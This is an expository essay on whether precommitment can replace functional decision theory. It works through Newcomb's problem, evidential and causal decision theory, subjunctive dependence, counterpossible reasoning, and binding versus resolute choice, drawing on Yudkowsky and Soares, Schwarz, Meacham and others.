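# Can Precommitment Replace Functional Decision Theory?

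## Newcomb's problem and three ways of choosing

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an account of rational choice for agents whose decisions someone else can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that an agent who follows FDT does not need binding precommitments, because she can adopt the best disposition on the spot. Others, including Schmied in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, argue that precommitment, or settling a later choice in advance, leads to the same choices without FDT's picture of the past. The disagreement is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

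### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands in front of a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and it put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that she would take only box B. The predictor has since left. Dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome, so a second million is worth as much to her as the first.

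| | Forecast: box B only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to decide is to ask how much money she can expect, given that she makes each choice. If she takes only box B, the predictor has probably foreseen it:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she takes both, the predictor has probably foreseen that too:

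0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this reckoning one box wins by $979,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the larger sum at one point, which is a slip; they give the correct figure elsewhere.)

The predictor need not be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability *q* whichever choice the agent makes, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000 × *q* and that of taking both is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *q*, so taking one box is better by this measure when *q* is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to create the disagreement.

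The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on the odds that box B contains the million. If it does, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000. If box B is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only box B yields nothing. The agent does not know which is true, but either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Decision theorists say that taking both boxes *dominates* taking one.

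Dominance reasoning is safe only when the act doesn't influence the facts that the reasoning takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so doesn't study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. The boxes don't seem to raise the same problem, since taking box A cannot empty box B. Lewis considered this causal independence essential to Newcomb's problem, and the early forecast only a vivid way of securing it. The predictor could make her forecast during the choice or even afterwards, provided the agent had no effect on it.

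In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes without relying on the causal dominance principle, which they reject as false. Professional philosophers remain split on the problem. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one, according to the entry *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

### What each theory holds fixed

To evaluate an act, an agent has to imagine the world in which she performs it. The theories differ on how much of the actual world she should keep the same in the imagined one.

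In evidential decision theory (EDT), she holds fixed only what she has already observed and updates the rest of her beliefs as if she had learned that she had performed the act. She then picks the act that would be the best news, meaning the one that maximises E(*V* | *x*, *a*), the expected value *V* given her observations *x* and her act *a*. The first calculation above works this way. Learning that she had taken one box would make her nearly sure that box B was full, so under EDT she takes one box.

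An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that her act does not cause. She maximises E(*V* | do(*a*), *x*), where "do" means that the act is imagined as an intervention from outside, which changes the act's effects but not its causes or anything else those causes produced. Let *p* be her probability that box B is full. Her choice does not alter *p*, so one box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two boxes are worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, which is larger for every value of *p*. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) summarise CDT as choosing the act with the best causal effect and evidential decision theory (EDT) as choosing the act with the best news value.

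EDT makes people rich in Newcomb's problem, but it gives an awkward answer in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of other people get the cancer. An agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. If she follows EDT, at least in its simple form, she abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. If she follows CDT, she smokes, because abstaining would not lower her risk of cancer. Most people side with CDT here, including many who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem.

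Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to deliver both of those verdicts. An FDT agent imagines her decision procedure giving a different result, and everything that depends on that result changing with it. An accurate forecast of her choice would change, but a lesion would not.

### Acts, policies and observations

In their usual form, both standard theories rank acts. An act is what the agent does on one occasion, while a policy, or decision rule, specifies what she would do for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem as described so far, the agent learns nothing new before she chooses, so choosing an act is equivalent to choosing a policy. The two are no longer equivalent when she can observe something before choosing.

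In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells discusses a variant called Viewcomb, in which the agent can look inside box B before choosing but must pay a fee to choose without looking. There are still only two acts, but an agent who looks has four policies: take one box whatever she sees, take both whatever she sees, or let the choice depend on the contents in one of two ways.

Suppose an EDT agent looks in box B and finds the million. She *updates* on what she has seen, meaning that she replaces her earlier probabilities with probabilities given the new information. She is now certain of the million, so her choice no longer gives her any evidence about it, and she prefers the $1,001,000 in both boxes to the $1,000,000 in box B alone. If she finds box B empty, she prefers $1,000 to nothing. She will take both boxes in either case, and both she and the predictor can work this out before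 she looks. She therefore expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she chooses blind, since she would then take only box B. She would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. (Wells assumes a predictor who is right 90% of the time and gets $799,000.) A CDT agent has no reason to avoid looking, because she takes both boxes whether she looks or not.

The EDT agent's trouble comes from judging each act by what she knows when she performs it. The policy "one box whatever I see" was worth far more than "both boxes whatever I see" by the beliefs she held before looking. An agent is *updateless* if she chooses the policy that is best by those earlier beliefs and then acts on it. Her act may still depend on what she sees in the box, if that is part of her policy, but she does not use the observation to re-rank the policies. Updatelessness is independent of the choice between causal and evidential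 evaluation. Either can be applied to policies using the earlier beliefs, which gives updateless CDT and updateless EDT. MacDermott and colleagues treat updatelessness as one of two features that set FDT apart from ordinary CDT, the other being a broader notion of what depends on the agent's decision.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box tend to leave with a million, and people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. One-boxers use this as an argument against two-boxers, asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis named the argument in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*

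Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million because it wasn't there when they chose. The riches, he wrote, "were reserved for the irrational". The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already reached the same conclusion, that a good enough predictor who rewards irrational behaviour will make irrational people rich.

Wells supports the reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills box B if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. A blue-eyed agent who takes one box every month makes about $1 million each time, and a green-eyed agent who takes both makes about $1,000. This doesn't show that taking one box is wise, because the blue-eyed agent had better opportunities and gave up $1,000 a month. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works from a brain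 scan and fills box B for people with a certain neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Then one-boxers do well because they have the property, and comparing their wealth with that of two-boxers doesn't show who chose better. Such comparisons are useful only when everyone had the same chances, as when a fair coin decides what is in the box.

This argument depends on whether a disposition to take one box is like having blue eyes, which an agent can't choose. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is not. They grant that a predictor might reward only agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no reason to choose alphabetically. But that predictor rewards a particular way of reaching decisions, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, however she decides. To get the million, she only has to be someone who will predictably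 take one box, and taking one box is something she can do. A causal decision theorist will grant that she can do it but deny that doing it now has any influence on what the predictor did yesterday, which returns the two sides to their original disagreement.

Lewis himself thought the exchange ended in a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny the two-boxers' moral that a predictor can always enrich the irrational. Suppose the predictor announces that from now on she will instead leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that EDT condemns. Once people believe her, making that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT no longer condemns it, and the story contradicts itself. By the evidential standard, a choice that people expect to bring a large enough reward is rational for that very reason. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise concludes that the argument does not settle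 the debate. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, is less satisfied with the two-boxers' reply, on the grounds that it shows only that CDT is consistent, which is not much, and does not address the feeling that making its followers predictably poorer counts against a theory.

EDT faces the same taunt. In Viewcomb, someone who looks in the box and takes only box B, whatever she sees, ends up richer on average than an EDT agent, who has to pay for her blindfold. Neither standard theory therefore passes the test of predictable wealth in every case, and Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case for FDT on that test.

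### Binding oneself before the prediction

The two camps nevertheless agree about an agent who can act before the predictor does. Suppose a CDT agent is offered a device that takes effect before the forecast and will force her to take one box. Installing it *causes* the predictor to expect one box, and so causes the million to be there. She expects $990,000 with the device, compared with $11,000 if she goes without it and takes both boxes, so CDT values the device at $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the same agent would turn down a device that stopped her from smoking in the lesion case, since it would not improve her chances of survival. CDT can thus use ordinary causation alone to explain why a binding commitment is worth making in the predictor case but not in the lesion case, which is a large part of why precommitment looks like a replacement for FDT.

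An agent can also prepare without a device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can recommend cultivating a disposition to take one box, well ahead of time, while still maintaining that taking one box is irrational. On this view, an agent who takes both boxes may have prepared badly, but she chooses well in her situation.

The dispute is over that unprepared agent. She may have been careless, or she may never have had the chance to precommit. Meacham describes a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born, so even an agent who can bind herself perfectly cannot influence it. Under CDT she takes both boxes and very probably leaves with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should take only one. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. A causal decision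 theorist accepts the premise but rejects the inference, because precommitting would have caused the million to be in the box, while taking one box after the forecast only loses her $1,000.

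## How functional decision theory chooses and what it says about the past

When an FDT agent compares her options, she treats an accurate forecast as varying with her choice, even though the predictor made the forecast earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares justify this with a relation they call *subjunctive dependence*, which is more than correlation but does not require causation.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly sure that the other does too, although neither calculator affects the other and their designs may differ. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum, which has only one answer. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function.

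Two calculators would agree even without the shared history that connects any two on Earth. If humans and aliens on different sides of the universe had each discovered arithmetic and built a calculator, the displays would still match. The colours of two calculators, by contrast, are only correlated. If one in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the Tokyo one pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of the new relation. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else.

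An FDT agent regards her decision procedure as a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A predictor who models her well, whether mentally, on paper or on a computer, computes the same function, so the forecast matches the act for the same reason that two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. If the model is rough, the match is less reliable, as it would be for the calculators if a cosmic ray might have struck one of them.

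A prediction can be accurate without depending on the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares co-wrote, includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes because the prediction doesn't depend on how she decides. In another of the paper's cases, Death uses an appointment book to find people. If the agent considers the book a reliable guide to where she will be, FDT treats its entries as depending on her decision procedure, even though Death knows nothing about how she thinks. The book and the eye-colour test might be equally accurate, so the difference must lie in why they are accurate.

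### The formula

Both CDT and FDT agents can work from a set of probabilities, *P*, and a graph, *G*. In a CDT agent's graph, the arrows show what causes what. An FDT agent's graph also shows what depends on the outputs of mathematical functions. In Newcomb's problem, her graph has a node for her decision procedure, with one arrow to her act and another to the forecast. In the smoking lesion problem, the decision procedure's node has an arrow to her act but none to the cancer.

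To evaluate an option, the agent intervenes on one node. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, sets out what this involves. Each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation, putting a chosen value in its place and recalculating everything downstream. Writing *V* for the value of the outcome and *x* for what the agent has observed, the two theories are:

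- CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E(*V* | do("FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*)" = *a*))

The second line is equation (4) in Yudkowsky and Soares. The agent supposes in turn that her decision procedure, given her present inputs, returns each of the available acts. She works out how good the world would be in each case and performs the act with the best result. The quotation marks (underlining in the original) mark the expression inside them as the name of a variable in her model. She can use the name before she knows the value, just as one can write "6288 + 1048" before adding it up. The model therefore contains a name for a calculation that takes the model as an input. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build such self-describing structures.

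One difference between the formulas is the variable the agent intervenes on. A CDT agent intervenes on her act, a physical event with no arrow to the forecast, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her procedure, which does have an arrow to it. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, setting that output to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 0.99, and setting it to "both boxes" makes the probability 0.01, so the FDT agent calculates the same expected values as an EDT agent.

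An FDT agent who knows herself is almost certain that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. One might object that she should then take both boxes and gain the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that her confidence depends on her procedure returning "one box". When she considers taking both, she supposes that the procedure returns something else, and under that supposition box B is probably empty.

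The other difference is in how an observation enters. A CDT agent updates on *x*. In FDT, *x* is one of the procedure's inputs, so it determines which output the agent is now choosing. What she does on seeing a full box and what she does on seeing an empty one are two separate variables. Looking in the box tells her which of them to set, but she goes on weighing the outcomes by the probabilities she had before she looked. This is what makes FDT updateless. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent picks a whole policy at once and then applies it to what she sees. They think the choice between the two versions matters only in some problems with several agents.)

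### A million dollars in plain view

The second difference matters only when the agent observes something before choosing. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will take only box B. She is right 99% of the time. In this case, the agent sees the million in box B before choosing.

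An agent who follows CDT or EDT takes both boxes, as she would after looking in Viewcomb. An FDT agent takes the variable for what she does on seeing a full box, sets it to each of its two values in turn, and works out what follows.

Suppose that the output is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and the agent takes $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor gets it wrong and leaves the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box, so a different output of her procedure decides what she does. If she takes both boxes in that case, she gets $1,000:

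0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Now suppose that the output is "both boxes". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees it and leaves the box empty, and the agent takes the $1,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong, the agent finds a full box and she takes everything:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

(The last product is $10,010, which the paper misprints as "$110,00".) The FDT agent therefore takes one box and leaves behind $1,000 she can see.

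The calculations assume that she takes the $1,000 if she finds an empty box, which FDT also supports. The predictor forecast only what she would do with a full box, so her choice with an empty one affects only whether she collects the $1,000. The assumption hardly matters to the comparison. If *q* is the probability that she takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, then taking one box when it is full is worth $990,000 + $10 × *q*, and taking both is worth $10,010 + $990 × *q*, so taking one box is better by at least $979,010. With *q* = 1, it is still better as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

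In this calculation, the agent is deciding whether to take both boxes when box B is full, yet 99% of the weight in the second sum falls on cases in which box B is empty and that decision never comes up. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, made the general point in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an FDT agent sometimes evaluates an act by looking only at scenarios in which she doesn't perform it. A person who considers refusing a blackmailer, for instance, mostly imagines never having received the threat. The theory therefore can't be CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if the agent acted differently, since any scenario in which she acted differently would have to include her doing so. Schwarz recommended replacing all talk of "if she were to take both boxes" with the supposition that FDT gives a certain output.

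### Whether the choice changes the past

An FDT agent thinks it foolish to imagine her decision procedure reaching a different result while an accurate forecast of that result stays the same. The second sum can therefore seem to let her reach back and empty the box, and Schmied describes FDT's advice in a similar case as "changing the past". Yudkowsky and Soares reject that description. On their account, an FDT agent who understands physics knows that information can't travel back in time, and she doesn't think her choice sends any signal to the forecast.

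Readers who commented on Schmied's post objected to the word "change". Changing a door's colour means making it one colour after it has been another. The claim about box B is that the agent's choice *determines* what was in it all along. Nobody thinks that the box was full in the morning and that her choice then made it empty that same morning. Schmied answered that, for someone who trusts what she sees, this still amounts to changing the past.

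A thought experiment about copies illustrates the distinction. On Monday, engineers save the complete state of a deterministic program and leave the file untouched. The original keeps running, and on Friday it considers which of two buttons to press and presses the left one. The engineers then run the saved copy on exactly the same inputs, and it presses the left button too. If the original had pressed the right button, so would the copy. It was already true on Monday that the saved state, run on these inputs, leads to the left button, but the program still made its choice on Friday, for reasons it considered then.

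In a deterministic world, the future is just as fixed as the past. Monday's conditions already settle what will happen on Saturday, yet most people still say that a decision on Friday can determine part of it. If an event can be settled in advance and still be up to the agent, then the fact that the past is settled can't by itself show that no part of it is up to her.

A causal decision theorist can accept everything in this thought experiment and reply that a rational agent should still consider only what she causes. The thought experiment also supports EDT as much as FDT, because pressing the left button is excellent evidence about what the copy does. It is most convincing for an exact copy on identical inputs, and much weaker for a predictor who is right 80% of the time from knowing the agent's habits, since the agent might reason her way to a choice those habits don't suggest. It therefore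 answers the charge that FDT relies on bad physics, but doesn't show that an agent ought to choose by this broader kind of dependence.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a related answer to the charge that FDT agents are deluded about what they control. A deterministic CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she chooses by imagining several. An FDT agent likewise chooses by imagining several outputs of her decision procedure, though it can return only one. They conclude that any principled objection to FDT's kind of control applies equally to CDT's. The comparison holds as far as determinism goes, but it is less exact in another respect, because an act that the laws of nature rule out is still logically possible, whereas a different output from a fixed function is not.

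Ordinary language doesn't settle the matter either. People usually answer "what if" questions by holding the past fixed and asking what would have followed. Sometimes they instead infer a different past from a different present, as in "If the kettle were boiling now, somebody would have switched it on a few minutes ago." This is called a *backtracking counterfactual*. Schwarz asks what someone who sees that box B is empty would get by taking it alone. The natural answer in English, he says, is an empty box. He grants that if the predictor is highly reliable, the question also has a backtracking reading on which she would get a million, and he credits this point to the philosopher Terence Horgan. But the other reading always remains available, and it becomes the more natural one as the predictor gets worse.

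FDT can't accept every backtracking claim. To smoke, an FDT agent has to reject the claim "If she smoked, she would have had the lesion." She reasons back from her choice only to things that compute or represent her procedure, but these can include decisions made long before hers. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT had meant not having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather exist, even miserably. Schwarz concludes that, under FDT, the man should have children. A commenter replied that the father's situation can't have been the same, since the father needed a reason of his own to have a child. Schwarz answered that he had supposed only that the son has reason to believe it was the same, and that he was willing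 to be corrected by a proper application of FDT. It is hard to say who is right without an agreed way to draw the graph.

### Whether there are other realities

FDT's calculation for taking both boxes gives most of the weight to the case where the box is empty, even though the agent can see that it is full. One could make sense of this by supposing that the empty box really exists somewhere. Schmied reports that supporters of FDT sometimes talk this way about a case called Bomb, in which the theory recommends accepting a horrible death after a very rare error by the predictor. They say that the agent is in the one reality where the predictor made an error, and that her choice spares an enormous number of other versions of her some inconvenience. Schmied objects that there is no reason to think these other versions exist.

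Yudkowsky and Soares call the scenarios an FDT agent imagines *hypotheticals* and compare them to notes on scratch paper, which the agent makes to weigh her options and then throws away. On their account, hypotheticals are neither beliefs nor possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. An FDT agent looking at a full box is as sure as anyone else that it is full. She imagines it empty only when she works out what would follow from taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares also stay neutral on whether functions and computations exist as abstract objects.

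On another reading, the agent is unsure whether they are real. A commenter whom Schwarz answers on his blog pointed out that a story about "you" being blackmailed leaves open whether you are the real person or a hypothetical one in somebody's forecast. The commenter argued that refusing to pay makes it very likely that you are the hypothetical one. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. That seems right if "hypothetical" is meant literally, because a person who doesn't exist can't make a choice.

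The idea is more plausible if the predictor forecasts by running a detailed simulation. The agent might then be inside it, looking at a simulated million, and leaving the simulated $1,000 would cause the predictor to fill the real box. An agent could reason this way consistently with CDT, but she would have to care about the money going to the real person outside, and the predictor would have to simulate people who can wonder whether they are in a simulation. FDT depends on neither assumption, because subjunctive dependence can hold even if the predictor uses only notes on paper.

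FDT can therefore do without other realities, but it is then harder to explain why an outcome that the agent has already ruled out should affect what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares again argue that FDT agents predictably end up richer, since they nearly always find the box full. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who already see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Schmied, who is sympathetic to FDT, suspects that anyone who tries to justify such choices as maximising the agent's utility will eventually have to address the metaphysical questions.

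### Supposing the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the last charge. If the agent's procedure returns "one box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity. It could no more return "both boxes" on that input than 6288 + 1048 could equal 3159. When an FDT agent asks what would happen if her procedure returned "both boxes", she is considering a *counterpossible*, a "what if" whose supposition is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* contains the same admission and adds that FDT also needs a theory of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together, since few predictors run an exact copy of anyone.

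Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that tries to avoid this problem but runs into it again. Instead of imagining that her function has a different output, which is impossible, the agent imagines using a different function, which is possible. She goes through a list of functions, asks how well she would do with each, and imitates the best. Let *d* be the function she actually uses, the one that searches the list. The predictor forecasts *d*. Now she imagines using *f*, which takes one box. If the forecast of *d* stays the same, so do the contents of the boxes, and a function that takes both boxes would earn her $1,000 more than *f*. She would then choose as a CDT agent does. To reach FDT's answer, she has to imagine that the predictor, while forecasting *d*, expects it to do what *f* does. She is then asking what an accurate forecast of *d* would have been if *d* had behaved differently,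 which is the original counterpossible.

Schwarz suggests another replacement. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem", which is an ordinary possibility even if it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this option without explanation, and Schwarz doesn't see why. It seems to work for a predictor who has studied the agent, because the predictor would have made a different forecast after studying a different kind of agent. It is less clear that it would work for the calculators, because what kind of agent someone is doesn't obviously settle what a similar agent does on the other side of the universe if nothing connects the two. FDT may therefore cover fewer cases if it gives up counterpossibles.

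Schwarz also explains why the impossible supposition is a serious problem. Mathematicians make such suppositions in proofs by contradiction and accept whatever follows, but anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT agents reasoned this way, they could conclude that if the procedure returned "both boxes", box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars, or a round square. The supposition may also make an agent's probabilities incoherent. She presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the supposition is false. If it does, her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT can use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility reasoning from more basic conditions on preference and belief, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

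It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to Newcomb's problem than it actually does may hold fixed its answer to an unrelated problem. If not, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in the other.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about a claim such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" before anyone knows whether it is a contradiction. They add that FDT agents need only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about how a predictor would have responded to a different output, and that people seem to manage those in daily life. The second point is stronger, because the mathematicians' claim might be true, whereas an FDT agent who understands her own theory has to reason from claims about her procedure's output that she is almost sure are false.

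They also make the same charge against causal decision theory. They say a causal decision theorist imagines the agent's body taking one box while her decision procedure still returns "both boxes", which is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 although the sum is 7336. Schwarz denies this. According to him, when causal decision theorists consider what would happen if the agent took one box, they suppose that her decision procedure returns "one box" as well. This is possible as long as "her decision procedure" means whichever one she happens to have. It becomes impossible only after one has identified her with a particular function, as FDT does from the start.

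Equation (4) doesn't show any of these difficulties. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operator that supposes any chosen logical sentence to be true, but remark that it isn't clear how to define one. They then avoid needing it by giving the agent a graph that already shows how everything depends on her procedure's output. The formula works if the graph is right, but the agent needs a way to get the graph. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have developed established methods for inferring the arrows in a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares know of nothing comparable for subjunctive dependence and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) repeats that there is no method for detecting such dependencies from raw data.

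The eye-colour predictor may have the same record as a predictor who models people's reasoning, yet an FDT agent should take both boxes from the first and only one from the second. The agent can't tell from past forecasts and choices which predictor she is facing. In the published examples, she is simply given this information. Sjölander complains that decision theorists often treat causal diagrams as aids to intuition when they should be exact mathematical objects, and the complaint has more force when some of the arrows aren't causal. Logicians continue to work on counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026), but rules for reasoning from an impossible supposition wouldn't be enough for an agent to work out which things in the world depend on her.

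### What a precommitment account has to do without

A precommitment account is an alternative to FDT only if it doesn't rely on the same graph. It can't treat the output of a fixed function as something that might have been different, so the link between agent and predictor has to be causal, or at least possible. The claim "If I install this device, the predictor will expect me to take one box" meets that condition, and one can test it by watching how the predictor treats people who have the device.

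The account can't allow an agent who sees a full box to count the likelihood that the box is empty as a reason not to take both boxes. She has to compare $990,010 with $11,000 before she knows what she will see, and a device, a plan or a rule has to carry the result to her later self. The account also can't explain the value of her present choice by what that choice determines about a past forecast.

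Schmied believes that precommitment can meet these demands and still yield FDT's recommendations, but concedes that an agent deciding what to commit to still needs the correct counterfactuals, for example when she deals with someone similar but not identical to her. She can find them by ordinary causal reasoning if an earlier commitment could have influenced the forecast. But if the forecast came before she could commit to anything, no commitment of hers could have influenced it, and Schmied has to explain why a commitment the agent never made should matter.

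## Kinds of precommitment

People use the word "precommitment" for three different things, and an argument that works for one often fails for another. *Binding* fixes a later act so that the agent has no further choice, as when Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens' singing. *Resolve* is deciding beforehand and then keeping to the decision by choice, as a captain without a rope might decide to hold his course and still hold it when he hears the song. *Hypothetical precommitment* is acting as one would have bound oneself to act, without having done so. A captain who knows nothing of the Sirens until he hears them might sail on because, had he known, he would have asked his crew to tie him up. Schmied's difficulty about a commitment the agent never made arises only for this third kind.

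### Binding

Meacham defines binding by the options an agent has. At any moment she faces a *decision problem*, made up of her degrees of belief, her utilities (numbers for how much she values each outcome) and the acts open to her. Her earlier choices affect which problems she faces later, so her possible futures form a branching tree. A *comprehensive strategy* assigns an available act to every decision problem she could face. To describe an agent who can bind herself, Meacham takes an ordinary tree and adds an act for each comprehensive strategy at every branching point. Each of these acts takes her straight to the final outcome she would have reached by following that strategy choice by choice. He also allows partial binding, which settles what she will do in some situations and leaves the rest open. The device that forces an agent to take one box is an example.

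On this definition, an agent who can bind herself has more options than other people but needs no special strength of character. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, use a puzzle called Satan's Apple to show how much the extra options can matter. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: half the apple, then a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes in two minutes. In Meacham's version, the value to Eve of eating a piece is its fraction of the apple, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

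Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no effect on her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, refusing the first piece won't prevent the bad outcome. If she is going to take only finitely many, accepting it does no harm. Either way, taking it makes her better off by 1/2. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. Eve can foresee this, and her tastes never change. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her position to that of someone with intransitive preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although Eve's preferences have no obvious defect.

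Suppose that at the first offer Eve can bind herself to take the first *n* pieces and no more. She stays in the Garden and gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is above 0.999 for ten pieces. No number is best, because one more piece is always slightly better, but both CDT and EDT allow her to pick a large number and bind herself to it. The binding must be perfect, however. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that if each later refusal had even an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing, Eve would be practically certain to take infinitely many pieces and lose the Garden anyway. Imperfect binding matters less in a single meeting with Newcomb's predictor, because there is only one small chance of failure.

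Binding gets Eve the result she wants, but it doesn't make refusing a piece the rational choice when Satan offers it. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* makes the corresponding point about the boxes. An agent who commits herself to one box turns her later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deliberating. It may well have been rational to arrange this, but the later self doesn't *decide* to take one box. Schwarz can therefore hold both that nobody can rationally decide to take one box and that a rational agent might end up taking one. FDT makes the stronger claim that taking one box is the rational choice for an agent who is still free to take both. Binding can produce the same actions as FDT without supporting that claim.

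### Resolve

An agent might instead be able to make a plan and always carry it out. Meacham argues that this willpower would be useless to an agent who follows standard decision theory, because she would have carried out a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and carrying out any other plan means she stops following the theory. Arntzenius and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Eve who can't bind herself but plans to take a million pieces and then stop. When the next piece arrives, she can change her mind, and by her own standards taking it is better than refusing, so the plan doesn't help her. Resolve can help only if it comes with a different account of what is rational at the moment of action. The philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman each developed one.

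McClennen calls his view *resolute choice*. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he describes the standard theory as letting an agent treat a rule only as a "maxim", which has no authority of its own when she chooses. He thinks that people can treat a rule as a real constraint on later choices, and that those who can't must settle for second best. He contrasts resolute choosers with the *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan among those she expects to carry out. According to the online summary of his chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice* (2012), a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay someone else to act for her when, however events turned out, she would have done better to act for herself and keep the fee.

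McClennen also has to explain why the later self should follow the earlier self's plan. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he answers that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. Coordination over time saves resources that she values at both times, so the later self benefits too.

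Gauthier's best-known proposal is *constrained maximisation*, from *Morals by Agreement* (1986). MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. Gauthier also argues that once someone has the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it, even though it limits her pursuit of her own preferences.

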